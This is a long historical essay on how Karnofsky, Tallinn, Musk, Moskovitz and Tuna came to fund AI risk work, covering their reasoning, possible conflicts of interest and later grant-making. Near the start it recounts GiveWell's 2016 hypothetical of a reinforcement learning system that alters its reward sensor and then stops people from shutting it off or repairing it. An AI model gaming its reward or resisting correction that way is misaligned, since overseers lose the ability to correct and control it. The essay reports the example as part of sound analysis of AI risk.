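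In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that earn more of it. DeepMind's program for Atari video games was rewarded with the game's score, and it was already an agent in Karnofsky's sense because it made the moves itself. To make it a tool, a programmer would have to add steps for showing and explaining each move to a person, which reinforcement learning doesn't require.

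Karnofsky had assumed that people could generally inspect a program's reasoning, but a deep learning system stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, and nobody can simply read its reasoning from them. In 2012 he knew that agents might be easier to build and that their workings might be obscure, but he thought both were unlikely.

In 2016, GiveWell used an example from reinforcement learning to explain how an accident might happen. Suppose a much more capable system acts in the real world and gets its reward from a sensor. It could earn the maximum reward by altering the sensor to report a perfect score for ever, and then it would have reason to stop anybody from switching it off or repairing the sensor. This behaviour solves the problem the programmers set, though it isn't what they wanted. It might not appear in testing, because a system would find the trick only if it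 were sophisticated enough.

The example makes the Singularity Institute's third step easier to picture. Nobody has to give the machine a sinister goal, and the flaw is in a method researchers were already using. But the example assumes a system capable enough to defend itself, and no system in 2016 was.

Karnofsky did not abandon the tool argument. GiveWell's 2015 report on the cause still listed it among the reasons for uncertainty, and said that advanced tools might arrive before agents and change the situation. But by 2016 he saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible.

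### What the experts' silence could show

Karnofsky's main inference was that experts had been quiet because they hadn't engaged with the argument. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the inference works.

Suppose that in 70 of 100 situations like the one he faced in 2012, experts have a strong rebuttal, and in the other 30 they don't. Then, in all 100 situations, a famous book makes the argument widely known.

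- If a strong rebuttal exists, a convincing version of it comes out 80 per cent of the time. That happens in 56 of the 70 cases and leaves 14 in which he hears nothing convincing.
- If none exists, something still looks convincing 10 per cent of the time. That happens in 3 of the 30 cases and leaves 27 in which he hears nothing convincing.

Karnofsky heard nothing convincing, so he must be in one of the remaining 41 cases. Experts have a strong rebuttal in only 14 of them, so the probability that they have one has fallen from 70 per cent to about 34 per cent.

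The calculation also shows why it mattered so much that Bostrom's book gave researchers a reason to answer. Before 2014, few had any reason to answer a small institute they might never have heard of, so their silence was weak evidence about whether they could.

The result depends on the 80 per cent figure, which is too high if critics stay silent or if the person judging their arguments misses a good one. The table shows the result if each problem halves his chance of hearing an argument he finds convincing, whether or not a strong rebuttal exists.

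| | Hears a convincing rebuttal if a strong one exists | Hears one if none exists | Chance that a strong one exists, after hearing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics speak up and he judges them well | 80% | 10% | 34% |
| Half of the critics stay silent | 40% | 5% | 60% |
| Half stay silent and he misses half of the good arguments | 20% | 2.5% | 66% |

In the last row, two years of listening have barely moved him from 70 per cent.

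Critics had some motive to reply, if only to counter the killer-robot headlines. But Karnofsky himself believed that successful researchers were often too busy to think carefully about long-term risks, and that some were afraid of seeming unserious. If that explains their silence before the book, it could also explain why they didn't write careful rebuttals afterwards.

The way Open Philanthropy judged the arguments is harder to defend. Karnofsky relied heavily on two technical advisers, Amodei and Steinhardt. Amodei was not a natural ally of MIRI, since he had told Tallinn in 2011 that there might be no danger to avert. But by 2016 the advisers had a stake in the subject. Karnofsky (2016), in a post named after the new research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. GiveWell also referred readers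 to a collection of objections and replies by Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI and now worked for GiveWell as a research analyst. GiveWell agreed with much of his analysis but said it had not examined the analysis closely.

GiveWell's reading of the open letter raises a similar doubt. GiveWell saw reason to worry whether the signatories wanted more research on losing control of AI or had signed without thinking about that danger. In the second case, its reason was that people well placed to examine the question were not doing so. These two possibilities can't both be evidence that a catastrophe is more likely. The second could still strengthen the case for funding, since it suggests that nobody was doing the work. GiveWell also allowed that it would have been reassured if a signatory had publicly explained why the danger wasn't serious.

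Open Philanthropy later looked for sceptics more directly. By the time of its 2016 decision, it had asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoken to 25, about three quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Most of the researchers hadn't spent much time on the question but seemed broadly supportive.

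A few prominent researchers whom Open Philanthropy suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards sympathetic people. Some may also have been polite to an organisation that might one day fund them. The conversations made Open Philanthropy only slightly more positive, which seems about right. Because they were confidential, they could not serve as the public assessment that Berger had wanted.

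Even a perfect version of the test would have shown only that experts had no strong rebuttal, which would not prove the argument right. But Karnofsky had lost his main reason for rejecting the argument without judging it himself. By September 2016, he had concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise", because the risks combined technical and social questions that belonged to no particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. That may well have been true, but people who doubt a danger seldom spend years studying it, so the people who had thought most about these risks were likely to be those who already took them seriously.

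### Adding to Musk's grants

By March 2015 Karnofsky and his colleagues had come to think AI risk was important, but they were no longer sure it was neglected. Musk had just promised $10 million, and Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced Musk had also convinced other donors, and that the cause was therefore no longer a good opportunity. Biosecurity remained Open Philanthropy's top priority among catastrophic risks.

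The applications to FLI's grant competition helped settle this. Lempel and Amodei read the first-round proposals and concluded that $6 million of Musk's money would not cover all the promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the review panel's meeting in late June, where they decided on a grant of $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

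Open Philanthropy wanted to fund the extra research, but it also feared that good researchers would lose interest in AI safety if their first proposals were rejected. This was the first competition meant to draw mainstream academics into the field.

FLI also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects drew only on the first year's money, so funding any of them made it hard to spend the whole budget. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction. Lempel also helped rework the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year rule.

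Open Philanthropy had some complaints about the process. FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's money as well as its advice, and had given it the impression that there were more very strong proposals than Open Philanthropy's staff found. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the grants were small for the work involved in applying. A few strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and deep learning ended up somewhat under-represented. One of the winners was a MIRI project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, so Open Philanthropy was co-funding a competition that supported MIRI three years after Karnofsky had advised donors not to support it.

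Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects were below the funding cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its money. FLI might have funded some of them anyway by giving other projects less. Six of the eight seemed to have gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei, who sat on the review panel, had argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and four eventually won grants.

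Lempel thought the benefits justified the money but was less sure that they justified his time. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was also more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research without changing it. Musk had feared something similar when he nearly withdrew.

### The 2016 decision

Open Philanthropy had once thought the field too small to need a full-time specialist. By September 2015 it saw interest growing quickly and was paying a contractor, Daniel Dewey, to survey the field. Dewey knew the subject well, having helped FLI run the grant competition and draft the open letter. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate at MIRI, so he was unlikely to conclude that the whole field was a mistake.

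The survey contributed to Open Philanthropy's view that the cause was still neglected. Only a few organisations focused on the risks, most of them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. Musk was now putting time and significant funding into OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on that scale.

In April 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI risk would be a major priority that year. Dewey would work on it full time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would spend a significant share of their time on it. Karnofsky expected this to slow down other work, including the choice of new causes.

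Karnofsky justified the decision with the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause. For importance, he put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10 per cent or more within 20 years. He said he had significantly changed his mind during 2015 about when it might arrive. Yet in 2011 Tallinn had given at least a 10 per cent chance of general AI within 20 years, and Karnofsky had called that a reasonable estimate. The two definitions differ, and it is easier to call someone else's estimate reasonable than to act on your own, but a shorter forecast can still explain only part of the change.

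Karnofsky also had not come to think that a catastrophe was likely. His rough impression was that the overall probability of a globally catastrophic accident was not high, because he expected people to take precautions. He put as much emphasis on the danger of people deliberately misusing powerful AI as on accidents. Tallinn had been much more pessimistic.

His biggest reservation had been about tractability. He used to think that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that present research would be useless. A 10 per cent chance within 20 years weakened that objection, because methods might not change that much in so short a time. Researchers had also told him about problems they could start on immediately, such as how to make a system detect when conditions differ from those it was trained in. He still thought the work might turn out to be useless.

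Open Philanthropy mainly committed staff time. It hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but set no such target for AI. By about September it had given around $7.5 million in total to AI risk, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the philanthropy press. Karnofsky said he would review the decision after a year. He acknowledged that his advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber" that exaggerated the cause's importance.

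### Lessons about "wacky" ideas

Karnofsky wanted to recognise the next such cause sooner, so he changed how he treated strange arguments. When no recognised expert endorsed an argument, he would be slower to assume it was wrong and quicker to suspect that experts hadn't engaged with it. He would also give more weight to ideas that attracted attention within effective altruism, and spend more time investigating them. He still refused to bet on an idea just because it was logical and had no obvious flaw.

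He had once distrusted simple arguments that led to surprising conclusions and made people uncomfortable. Now he thought they deserved serious attention until somebody found a flaw, which brought him closer to Tallinn's habit of checking arguments for bugs.

Karnofsky had changed his mind partly because of history. GiveWell's staff had looked through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and he found more impressive ones than he expected, many of them achieved without much trial and error. He had also been reading about thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple logic to argue for abolishing slavery, giving women equal rights and decriminalising homosexual acts long before most people agreed.

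These examples show that an argument can sound absurd and be right, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens. Historians write about Bentham partly because he was right about so much, and they have mostly forgotten the people whose simple, surprising arguments were wrong. Karnofsky knew about this bias. He looked up famous scientists to see whether they had been badly wrong outside their own subjects, and found fewer cases than he expected. But those scientists were famous for having been right about something, so his search had the same bias.

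AI risk was also one of his main examples of an idea that had seemed wacky and later looked prescient. It made him think better of the effective altruism community, which in turn made him more willing to believe its arguments about AI. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had influenced one another. He also wrote that it was too early to count AI risk as a success for his new approach, because its importance was far from settled.

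Karnofsky thought new evidence had changed his mind, and did not think he had been stubborn or had misunderstood the arguments before 2012. He said he would not necessarily consider readers unreasonable if they still held his old opinion, and he thought people with little time to investigate could quite defensibly keep giving to GiveWell's top charities.

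## What besides the arguments could explain the giving?

Karnofsky thought that new evidence had changed his mind, and the other funders also tend to say they were persuaded by an argument they couldn't fault. Critics offer less flattering explanations, noting that some of the funders own shares in AI companies, that several spent time with people who looked forward to remaking humanity, and that Karnofsky lived with a member of the community he came to agree with. Another possibility is that the argument persuades very few people, and the funders are the ones who happened to be receptive to it.

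### Shares in the companies they feared

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a harsh version of the financial charge in a paper for the journal First Monday. They argue that the movement to build general AI centralises power and uses the language of safety "to evade accountability". They criticise the movement as a whole, but the charge extends easily to its funders. Someone who owns part of an AI company may gain from warning about AI, because the warnings make the product sound powerful and the company sound responsible.

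Tallinn now has a great deal to gain. Anthropic went public in November 2026. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, citing Forbes, reports that he had put about $60 million into the company in 2021 and 2022, and that his remaining 1.15 per cent was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price. His exact stake is not public. *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026), in the Estonian business daily Äripäev, says estimates differ by billions of euros and puts his whole fortune at about €15.5 billion. Äripäev's 2024 rich list had valued it at €474 million, according to the paper's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025).

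But a stake can't explain a gift that came before it.

| | First gift for work on AI risk | AI stakes known before it | AI stakes after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | About 2009 | None | DeepMind, which started in 2010; Anthropic, 2021 and 2022 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | August 2015 | Vicarious, from 2011 | Anthropic, 2021 |

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic cannot explain his first donation, which came about twelve years earlier. Pokk (2021), in *Jaan Tallinn vedas 124 miljoni dollari suurust investeerimisringi*, reported his lead role in the company's first big funding round on 1 June 2021. A financial motive is harder to rule out for his later gifts, because he was an early backer of DeepMind and sat on its board.

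Moskovitz's Anthropic shares can't explain the 2015 grant either, but his stake in Vicarious could, and Musk's earlier stakes could explain his own gift. Still, the grant would have been an odd way to help Vicarious, since it funded an open competition, mostly for academics, and Open Philanthropy's staff decided to make it after reading the proposals.

A financial interest can also sustain a belief that began for other reasons. One test is whether the believer does things that would cost him money. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, an interview from around the time of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI development, Tallinn said he was disappointed that Anthropic had not signed. He wanted governments to cap the computing power companies could use to train new models, and he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing what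 Anthropic did. A shareholder who cared only about the price of his shares would not usually say this, although a cap might also benefit him by protecting the leading companies from newcomers.

Tallinn has given several reasons for investing. In a 2021 Ärileht interview, *IT-maailma superstaar Jaan Tallinn annetab kümneid miljoneid eurosid*, he said he had bought into several companies simply to hinder developments that could become dangerous. CzechCrunch quotes him as saying he invests in AI companies so he can be there and talk to people. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

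The last reason is the most developed. Tallinn later told a critic online that Anthropic would have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms. If so, his money did little to speed the company up, but it did good only if he could influence the company in ways an ordinary investor would not have tried. He passed up a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI. By the time of the Semafor interview, he had concluded that "Plan A failed", because people in the industry worried in private but avoided acting on their worries in public.

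He described his current policy to the same critic as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he accepted that the criticism was fair. In 2021 he had hesitated because he might seem to endorse Anthropic, and he had discussed that risk with Yudkowsky. Fear of AI didn't oblige anyone to invest in the company. Wei Dai, whose comment on security proofs Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, turned down a chance to do so because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

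Tallinn admits that the policy also has a practical weakness. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI arrives soon, the proceeds may come too late to spend. Even after the flotation, early shareholders had to wait several months to sell.

People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he did not expect to get rich from it, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. Tuna similarly says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that the couple backed AI laboratories "before it was obvious" they would make money. Both claims are plausible for 2021, but they come from the investors' side.

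Moskovitz held shares in Anthropic for almost four years while his and Tuna's money also paid for work on how to make AI companies safer. In early 2025, the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The magazine estimated the stake at $500 million that November, when Moskovitz's personal fortune was about $11 billion. The move stops the couple from profiting personally, but a conflict remains because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

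### A shared ideology

Gebru and Torres's main argument is about beliefs. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism favours using technology to enhance people, for example by giving them much longer lives or new senses. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* dates the acronym to when Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the site.

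The paper traces the values behind general AI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and argues that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that tradition survive in the movement. According to Time, the two also think these ideologies affect what their followers will tolerate.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* offers an explanation of how general AI became a dominant goal. That explanation also suggests an answer to a different question, why anyone paid to make AI safe. Someone who already hopes for superhuman minds has accepted much of the first two steps of the Singularity Institute's argument before reading Yudkowsky, and needs persuading only that the result could be bad.

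The Atkinses fit this description best. They were Extropians before they became donors, and they were paying for an attempt to build superintelligent AI. Thiel fits partly, since he funded research on longer life and found the Singularity exciting. But sharing these hopes never made him very afraid of misaligned AI, and he eventually stopped giving.

Larry Page's case counts against the theory that transhumanist hopes made people receptive to warnings about AI. He expected people to merge with intelligent machines, which is closer to transhumanism than anything Musk said in their quarrel. Yet Page dismissed the danger, while Musk, who called himself "pro-human", paid for research on it. Transhumanist hopes may instead make people interested in powerful AI without determining whether they will fear it.

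Tuna had a different background. Forbes India reports that she grew up with a Muslim father and a Methodist mother, married a Jewish man and practises Buddhist meditation. She regards her access to great wealth as an accident, and feels a spiritual motive to calculate how to use it to help the most people. Her first large gifts paid for malaria nets and treatment for parasitic worms. Effective altruism is one of the seven beliefs in the TESCREAL acronym, so the acronym covers her even though she prefers to emphasise effective altruism's ideas over the label.

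This breadth is the theory's main problem. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the beliefs as loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. We learn very little about the funders from it. A category that includes both an Extropian who wants to build a superintelligence and a donor who starts with bed nets would cover nearly everybody in this history, including people who never gave money to AI safety.

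People can also distrust general AI without sharing the funders' worldview. Gebru and Torres reject that worldview but still think people should not try to build general AI. They end their paper by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a supposedly all-knowing machine.

### Friends and housemates

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, offers a social explanation that doesn't assume donors were greedy or followed a creed. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes her work as a study of how ideologies about AI spread through institutions. She and her colleagues examined AI safety as an epistemic culture, a group with its own ways of producing and judging knowledge. They first traced how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. Then they looked at four ways the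 combined community develops and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions.

On this account, a funder might read the community's forum, consult the forecasters it respects, pay for research by people it recommends, then treat the research as evidence that he was right, and everyone involved could be sincere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a similar danger, arguing that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

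Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community and did not explore neighbouring ones in depth, such as researchers who document present harms. Their study therefore can't show that this community is unusually closed, since most fields have their own journals, prizes and career advice. The study also doesn't follow any particular donor from doubt to belief, as a test of what persuaded the funders would need to do.

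Karnofsky is the best test case for social influence because he raised the possibility himself. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that his changing social circle had been a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and by then worked for Open Philanthropy. Beckstead knew many more people in the effective altruism community, and Karnofsky heard some of their views through him. His other housemates sympathised with the movement but were not closely involved. Otherwise he had little social contact with the community, though he had a fair amount of contact through work.

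That distinction between social and professional contact is slight when a colleague lives in your house. Beckstead also led Open Philanthropy's new grants to help the effective altruism community grow, and he was one of the people who would spend much of 2016 on AI risk. Karnofsky had come to see the community as the nearest thing his organisation had to a "peer group". Some of this probably affected which arguments he took seriously.

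On the other hand, years of contact alone had not persuaded him. After meeting Vassar and Shulman, he got to know other members of their circle in New York and went to the 2011 Singularity Summit, but he still published his case against the institute in 2012.

His move to San Francisco brought him closer to effective altruists and to the people in machine learning whose reports helped change his mind. He gained the new friends and the new evidence at the same time, so their effects are very hard to separate.

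Karnofsky also described a change in his own views that either side could cite as evidence. He had once tried to become more like people with solid achievements, and expected to move closer to their conventional views as he learned more, but he moved towards the effective altruists instead. He concluded that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about such questions. A reader of Ahmed might answer that someone would feel this way after joining a community that rewards careful thought about those questions.

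It is clearer in Tallinn's case that the interest came before the social ties. In a comment on his 2024 giving, he explained that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everybody who knew about it lived in the Bay Area, with a few at Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. Those ties could have kept him interested for the next fifteen years, but he had read Yudkowsky on his own.

Some of the closest ties formed too late to explain the initial giving. Karnofsky had made AI risk a priority in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Fortune (2025) reports that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife. The ties now extend to the press. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which maps many of these connections, discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the former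 Open Philanthropy.

### The people who did not pay

William Schambra of the Hudson Institute thought that almost nobody would find this sort of philanthropy compelling. If he was right, a historian who studied only the few people who did would greatly overestimate how persuasive the arguments were, and would treat whatever those people had in common as a cause of their giving.

Knowing whether growing up reading science fiction helps explain the giving requires knowing how many people who heard the case and didn't give also read it. In a hypothetical group of 100 wealthy technologists who hear the case, five fund it, and four of those five grew up reading science fiction. If 76 of the other 95 did too, the proportion is 80 per cent in both groups, and reading it doesn't help explain who gave. If only 19 of the 95 did, then 4 of the 23 readers gave, compared with 1 of the 77 others, so readers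 were about thirteen times as likely to give.

Nobody has surveyed the wealthy people who heard the arguments and did not fund the work, but a few are known. Bill Gates praised Bostrom's book and publicly sided with Musk, agreeing about as strongly as any funder did at the time, but his foundation kept funding global health, poverty and education. Larry Page heard the warning repeatedly from Musk, a close friend, but rejected it and bought DeepMind for Google.

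Gates accepted the danger but still spent his money on other things. He already had a large foundation with its own staff and causes. Tallinn was looking for something to do after Skype, and Tuna had described herself and Moskovitz as a blank slate. Musk had other causes, but Tegmark brought him a programme that was ready to fund. The explanation that the others had room for a new cause fits better than the idea that Gates found the argument weaker than they did, though one case can't establish it.

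Open Philanthropy's other clients provide a second comparison, because they had the same adviser as Moskovitz and Tuna. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* reports that outside donors gave more than $300 million over about two years on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, mostly to global health. According to Forbes India, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, who is married to Page, were among the billionaires who helped start two funds of more than $100 million each, one for lead poisoning and one for economic growth.

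So trusting these advisers was not enough to turn a donor towards AI risk. The comparison is rough, because these donors arrived about a decade later, when AI safety had far more money, and nobody has reported which causes the advisers pitched to them. They are also more like Moskovitz and Tuna than they seem, since the largest share of the couple's own giving has gone to global health too. But Moskovitz and Tuna accepted the advisers' whole method, including the strange causes it led to, while an outside donor could join a single fund and ignore the rest.

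### How far to trust the funders' memories

Every test so far depends on knowing what the funders thought and when, and most of that evidence comes from their own accounts, given years later. By then AI had advanced, and people were respected for having worried about it early. The funders may therefore remember their doubts as shorter and their reasons as better than they were.

Later accounts of Tallinn's story don't always match the earlier records. Semafor says he was a sceptic until he met Yudkowsky in March 2009, but in an email sent before that meeting, Tallinn had already called preparing for AI one of humanity's top tasks. Semafor also reports that he was introduced to Dario Amodei through MIRI, while Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* says the two moved in overlapping effective altruist circles. Both versions suggest that the two shared a worry, but in the earliest dated record of them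 together, GiveWell's phone call of May 2011, Amodei was helping Karnofsky argue against Tallinn.

The table compares what survives from the time with what each funder later had to protect.

| Funder | Views recorded at the time | At stake in later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Atkins | Mailing-list post, 2000 | No later account found |
| Thiel | Magazine interview, 2007 | His distance from a group that had disappointed him |
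| Tallinn | Email to Yudkowsky; exchange with Karnofsky, 2011 | A name for early warning; Anthropic shares |
| Musk | Television interview and tweets, 2014 | His lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Karnofsky | Posts of 2010, 2012 and 2014 | A cause he had persuaded others to fund |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Investor's press release, 2012 | Their AI grants; Anthropic shares |

Karnofsky was the most careful about the limits of his memory. He introduced his early opinions with "as I recall" and told readers where to find documents from the time. The earliest he could point to dated from March 2010, so his memory is the only source for his first three years of contact with the institute's ideas. He thought the best record of his early views was a document he had shared in 2011, and he admitted that the earlier ones were vaguer.

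Admissions that embarrass the speaker deserve more trust than other statements. Moskovitz gains nothing by calling his old reasoning "so dumb", and Tallinn gains little by saying that his plan failed. But these admissions are mostly about what the two men got wrong later or before they were convinced, so they don't show what convinced them.

The 2011 exchange is the best record of a funder defending his beliefs before anyone knew how AI would turn out. Tallinn faced a well-prepared opponent, gave numbers and conceded several points. Even this evidence is flawed, because he edited the notes of the call and may already have owned part of DeepMind. The exchange also took place two years after his first gift, so it is better evidence of why he kept giving than of why he started.

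## Did the route shape what each funder paid for later?

Funders may misremember what persuaded them, but grant lists and sworn testimony give a firmer record of what they paid for afterwards. A good deal of that spending doesn't follow from how each funder came to the subject, but some of it seems to. Essays convinced Tallinn, and he kept supporting the community that grew up around them. Musk feared what Google would do with AI, and he helped build a competitor. Moskovitz and Tuna adopted a method for choosing causes, and they left much of the choosing to staff.

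### Tallinn's seed money

In a 2018 conversation in San Francisco, Tallinn said his policy was to give seed money to smart people who shared his concern and wanted to work on existential risk, then give more to those who stuck around and became productive. Over about ten years he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects, almost all of them nonprofits. He thought a group that pursued both profit and the good of the world would have to trade one against the other.

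He had decided in 2017 to give much more. His half-joking reason was that the human economy might well not survive human-level AI, so there was no point in having the most money on the day it became worthless. Robin Hanson had given donors the opposite advice, to save their resources until the problem was clearer, which works only if the savings can still buy something by then.

From late 2019, much of Tallinn's money went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises rounds of grant recommendations. The table adds up the rounds listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except for the 2025 figure, which comes from its later announcement.

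| Rounds | Total |
|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |

These totals are only a rough guide to Tallinn's own giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has worked with more than one funder in a round, so some of the money may not be his. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised and Tallinn asked the fund to count. He also gave through other channels.

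In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn made a public commitment to donate from 2020 to 2024. His commitment for 2024 was $42 million, or 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency ($2,100). He reported that his donations that year funded $51 million in grants to final recipients, plus $2 million for administration and software. That is about 10,000 times his first cheque to the Singularity Institute.

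Even before most of this growth, Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor, though Musk was far better known for worrying about it. Kahn was probably not comparing dollars, since Musk had by then promised or given nearly $50 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and OpenAI, while the fund's first three rounds came to about $7.5 million. But Tallinn had been working on the problem for more than a decade.

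### A panel instead of a patron

Tallinn gives away $51 million a year and can't get to know every applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how he delegates the choice to twelve "recommenders". Each one writes a marginal utility function for the applications, estimating how much good each further dollar would do.

Suppose a recommender gives one group 10 points for every thousand dollars up to $100,000, and 4 points for every thousand after that. She gives a second group 6 points for every thousand up to $200,000. If she has $200,000 to allocate, she should give the first $100,000 to the first group and the rest to the second, because another thousand dollars would then earn 6 points there and only 4 at the first group.

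Tallinn writes similar functions for the recommenders to specify how far he wants to defer to each. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers, software simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. This process is at least as formal as anything Open Philanthropy did when it chose AI risk as a cause, even though Tallinn is thought to rely on personal trust.

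The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure is much like the habit Tallinn described in 2018 of making a small grant early and a larger one after a closer look. Before an application reaches the recommenders, it normally needs a "speculation grant" from somebody whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen. According to the fund, most groups receive this money within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months.

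Personal trust also affects who sits on the panel. Four of the six main-track recommenders agreed to be named. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon run MIRI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, and Nathan Labenz had interviewed Tallinn on stage in 2018. Two smaller tracks, on fairness and freedom, had their own recommenders.

The 2025 round recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, just under 5 per cent of the total. The main track, where Soares and Bourgon sat, accounted for only $46,000 of this, perhaps because they stayed out of decisions about their own institute. Nearly all the rest came from the freedom track. MIRI would get $1,392,000 of the total recommended for it only if other donors gave too. Tallinn had placed a similar condition on funding for the institute in 2010.

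The matching pledges address a problem he had noticed by 2018, when he said he couldn't easily give more to one Berkeley charity without his donations making up too much of its income. By 2025 he was calling the fund's money "ridiculously contested" and wanted applicants to raise more elsewhere.

### How far did he stay loyal to Yudkowsky's circle?

Tallinn expressed his respect for Yudkowsky again in April 2026, and he has continued to fund the places where Yudkowsky's ideas spread. He told Hsu that he had backed Oliver Habryka and his team, who revived the forum Less Wrong after it had decayed. They later opened a co-working space in Berkeley, and Tallinn liked it enough to support their plan for a permanent venue, Lighthaven, where he gave the interview. The team's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, received a recommendation for $1,311,000 in the 2025 round.

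The round also included recommended grants of about $200,000 to $260,000 each for three named researchers, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. Few large foundations fund individuals this way. A donor who discovered the subject by reading a self-taught theorist has more reason than most to think the next good idea could come from someone outside a university.

The largest listed recommendation, $2,035,000, went to the AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast *AI 2027*. Tallinn told Hsu that he mostly defers to its authors, or to others in the community, about when powerful AI will arrive, so he helps pay for forecasts he relies on. Their agreement with his worries is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had other funders, though he may have picked excellent forecasters.

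Yet the whole list contains nearly 90 recommendations, and many went to groups that have little to do with Yudkowsky. The AI Policy Institute's $1,635,000 was slightly more than MIRI's. The recommendations also included $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, about $1 million for a policy centre at the RAND Corporation, and $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell.

Tallinn's strategy changed as well. He told Hsu that he first supported a few niche groups and tried to make the subject respectable in universities. Later he and FLI tried to persuade legislators, but they had made little progress with the current US administration. Now he wants to create public demand for rules. He also now thinks that some technical safety research helped companies make AI more capable, and that the movement needs a broader mix of people, because the people who first worried about such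 an abstract danger are far from typical.

These changes look like responses to a faster race between companies and to governments that wouldn't act. None of them follows from how he first heard the argument.

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million of his money, including $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Farm animal welfare was already an Open Philanthropy priority in 2016, so two funders who started from very different places had begun to pay for some of the same causes, though partly for different reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund argues that the way people treat animals now may influence how AI treats other sentient beings.

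### Musk's $38 million

Musk gave OpenAI much more than he had promised FLI. Ortutay reports that he gave the new laboratory about $38 million from December 2015 to May 2017, or roughly $25 million a year. His $10 million for FLI, spread evenly over three years, would be about $3.3 million a year.

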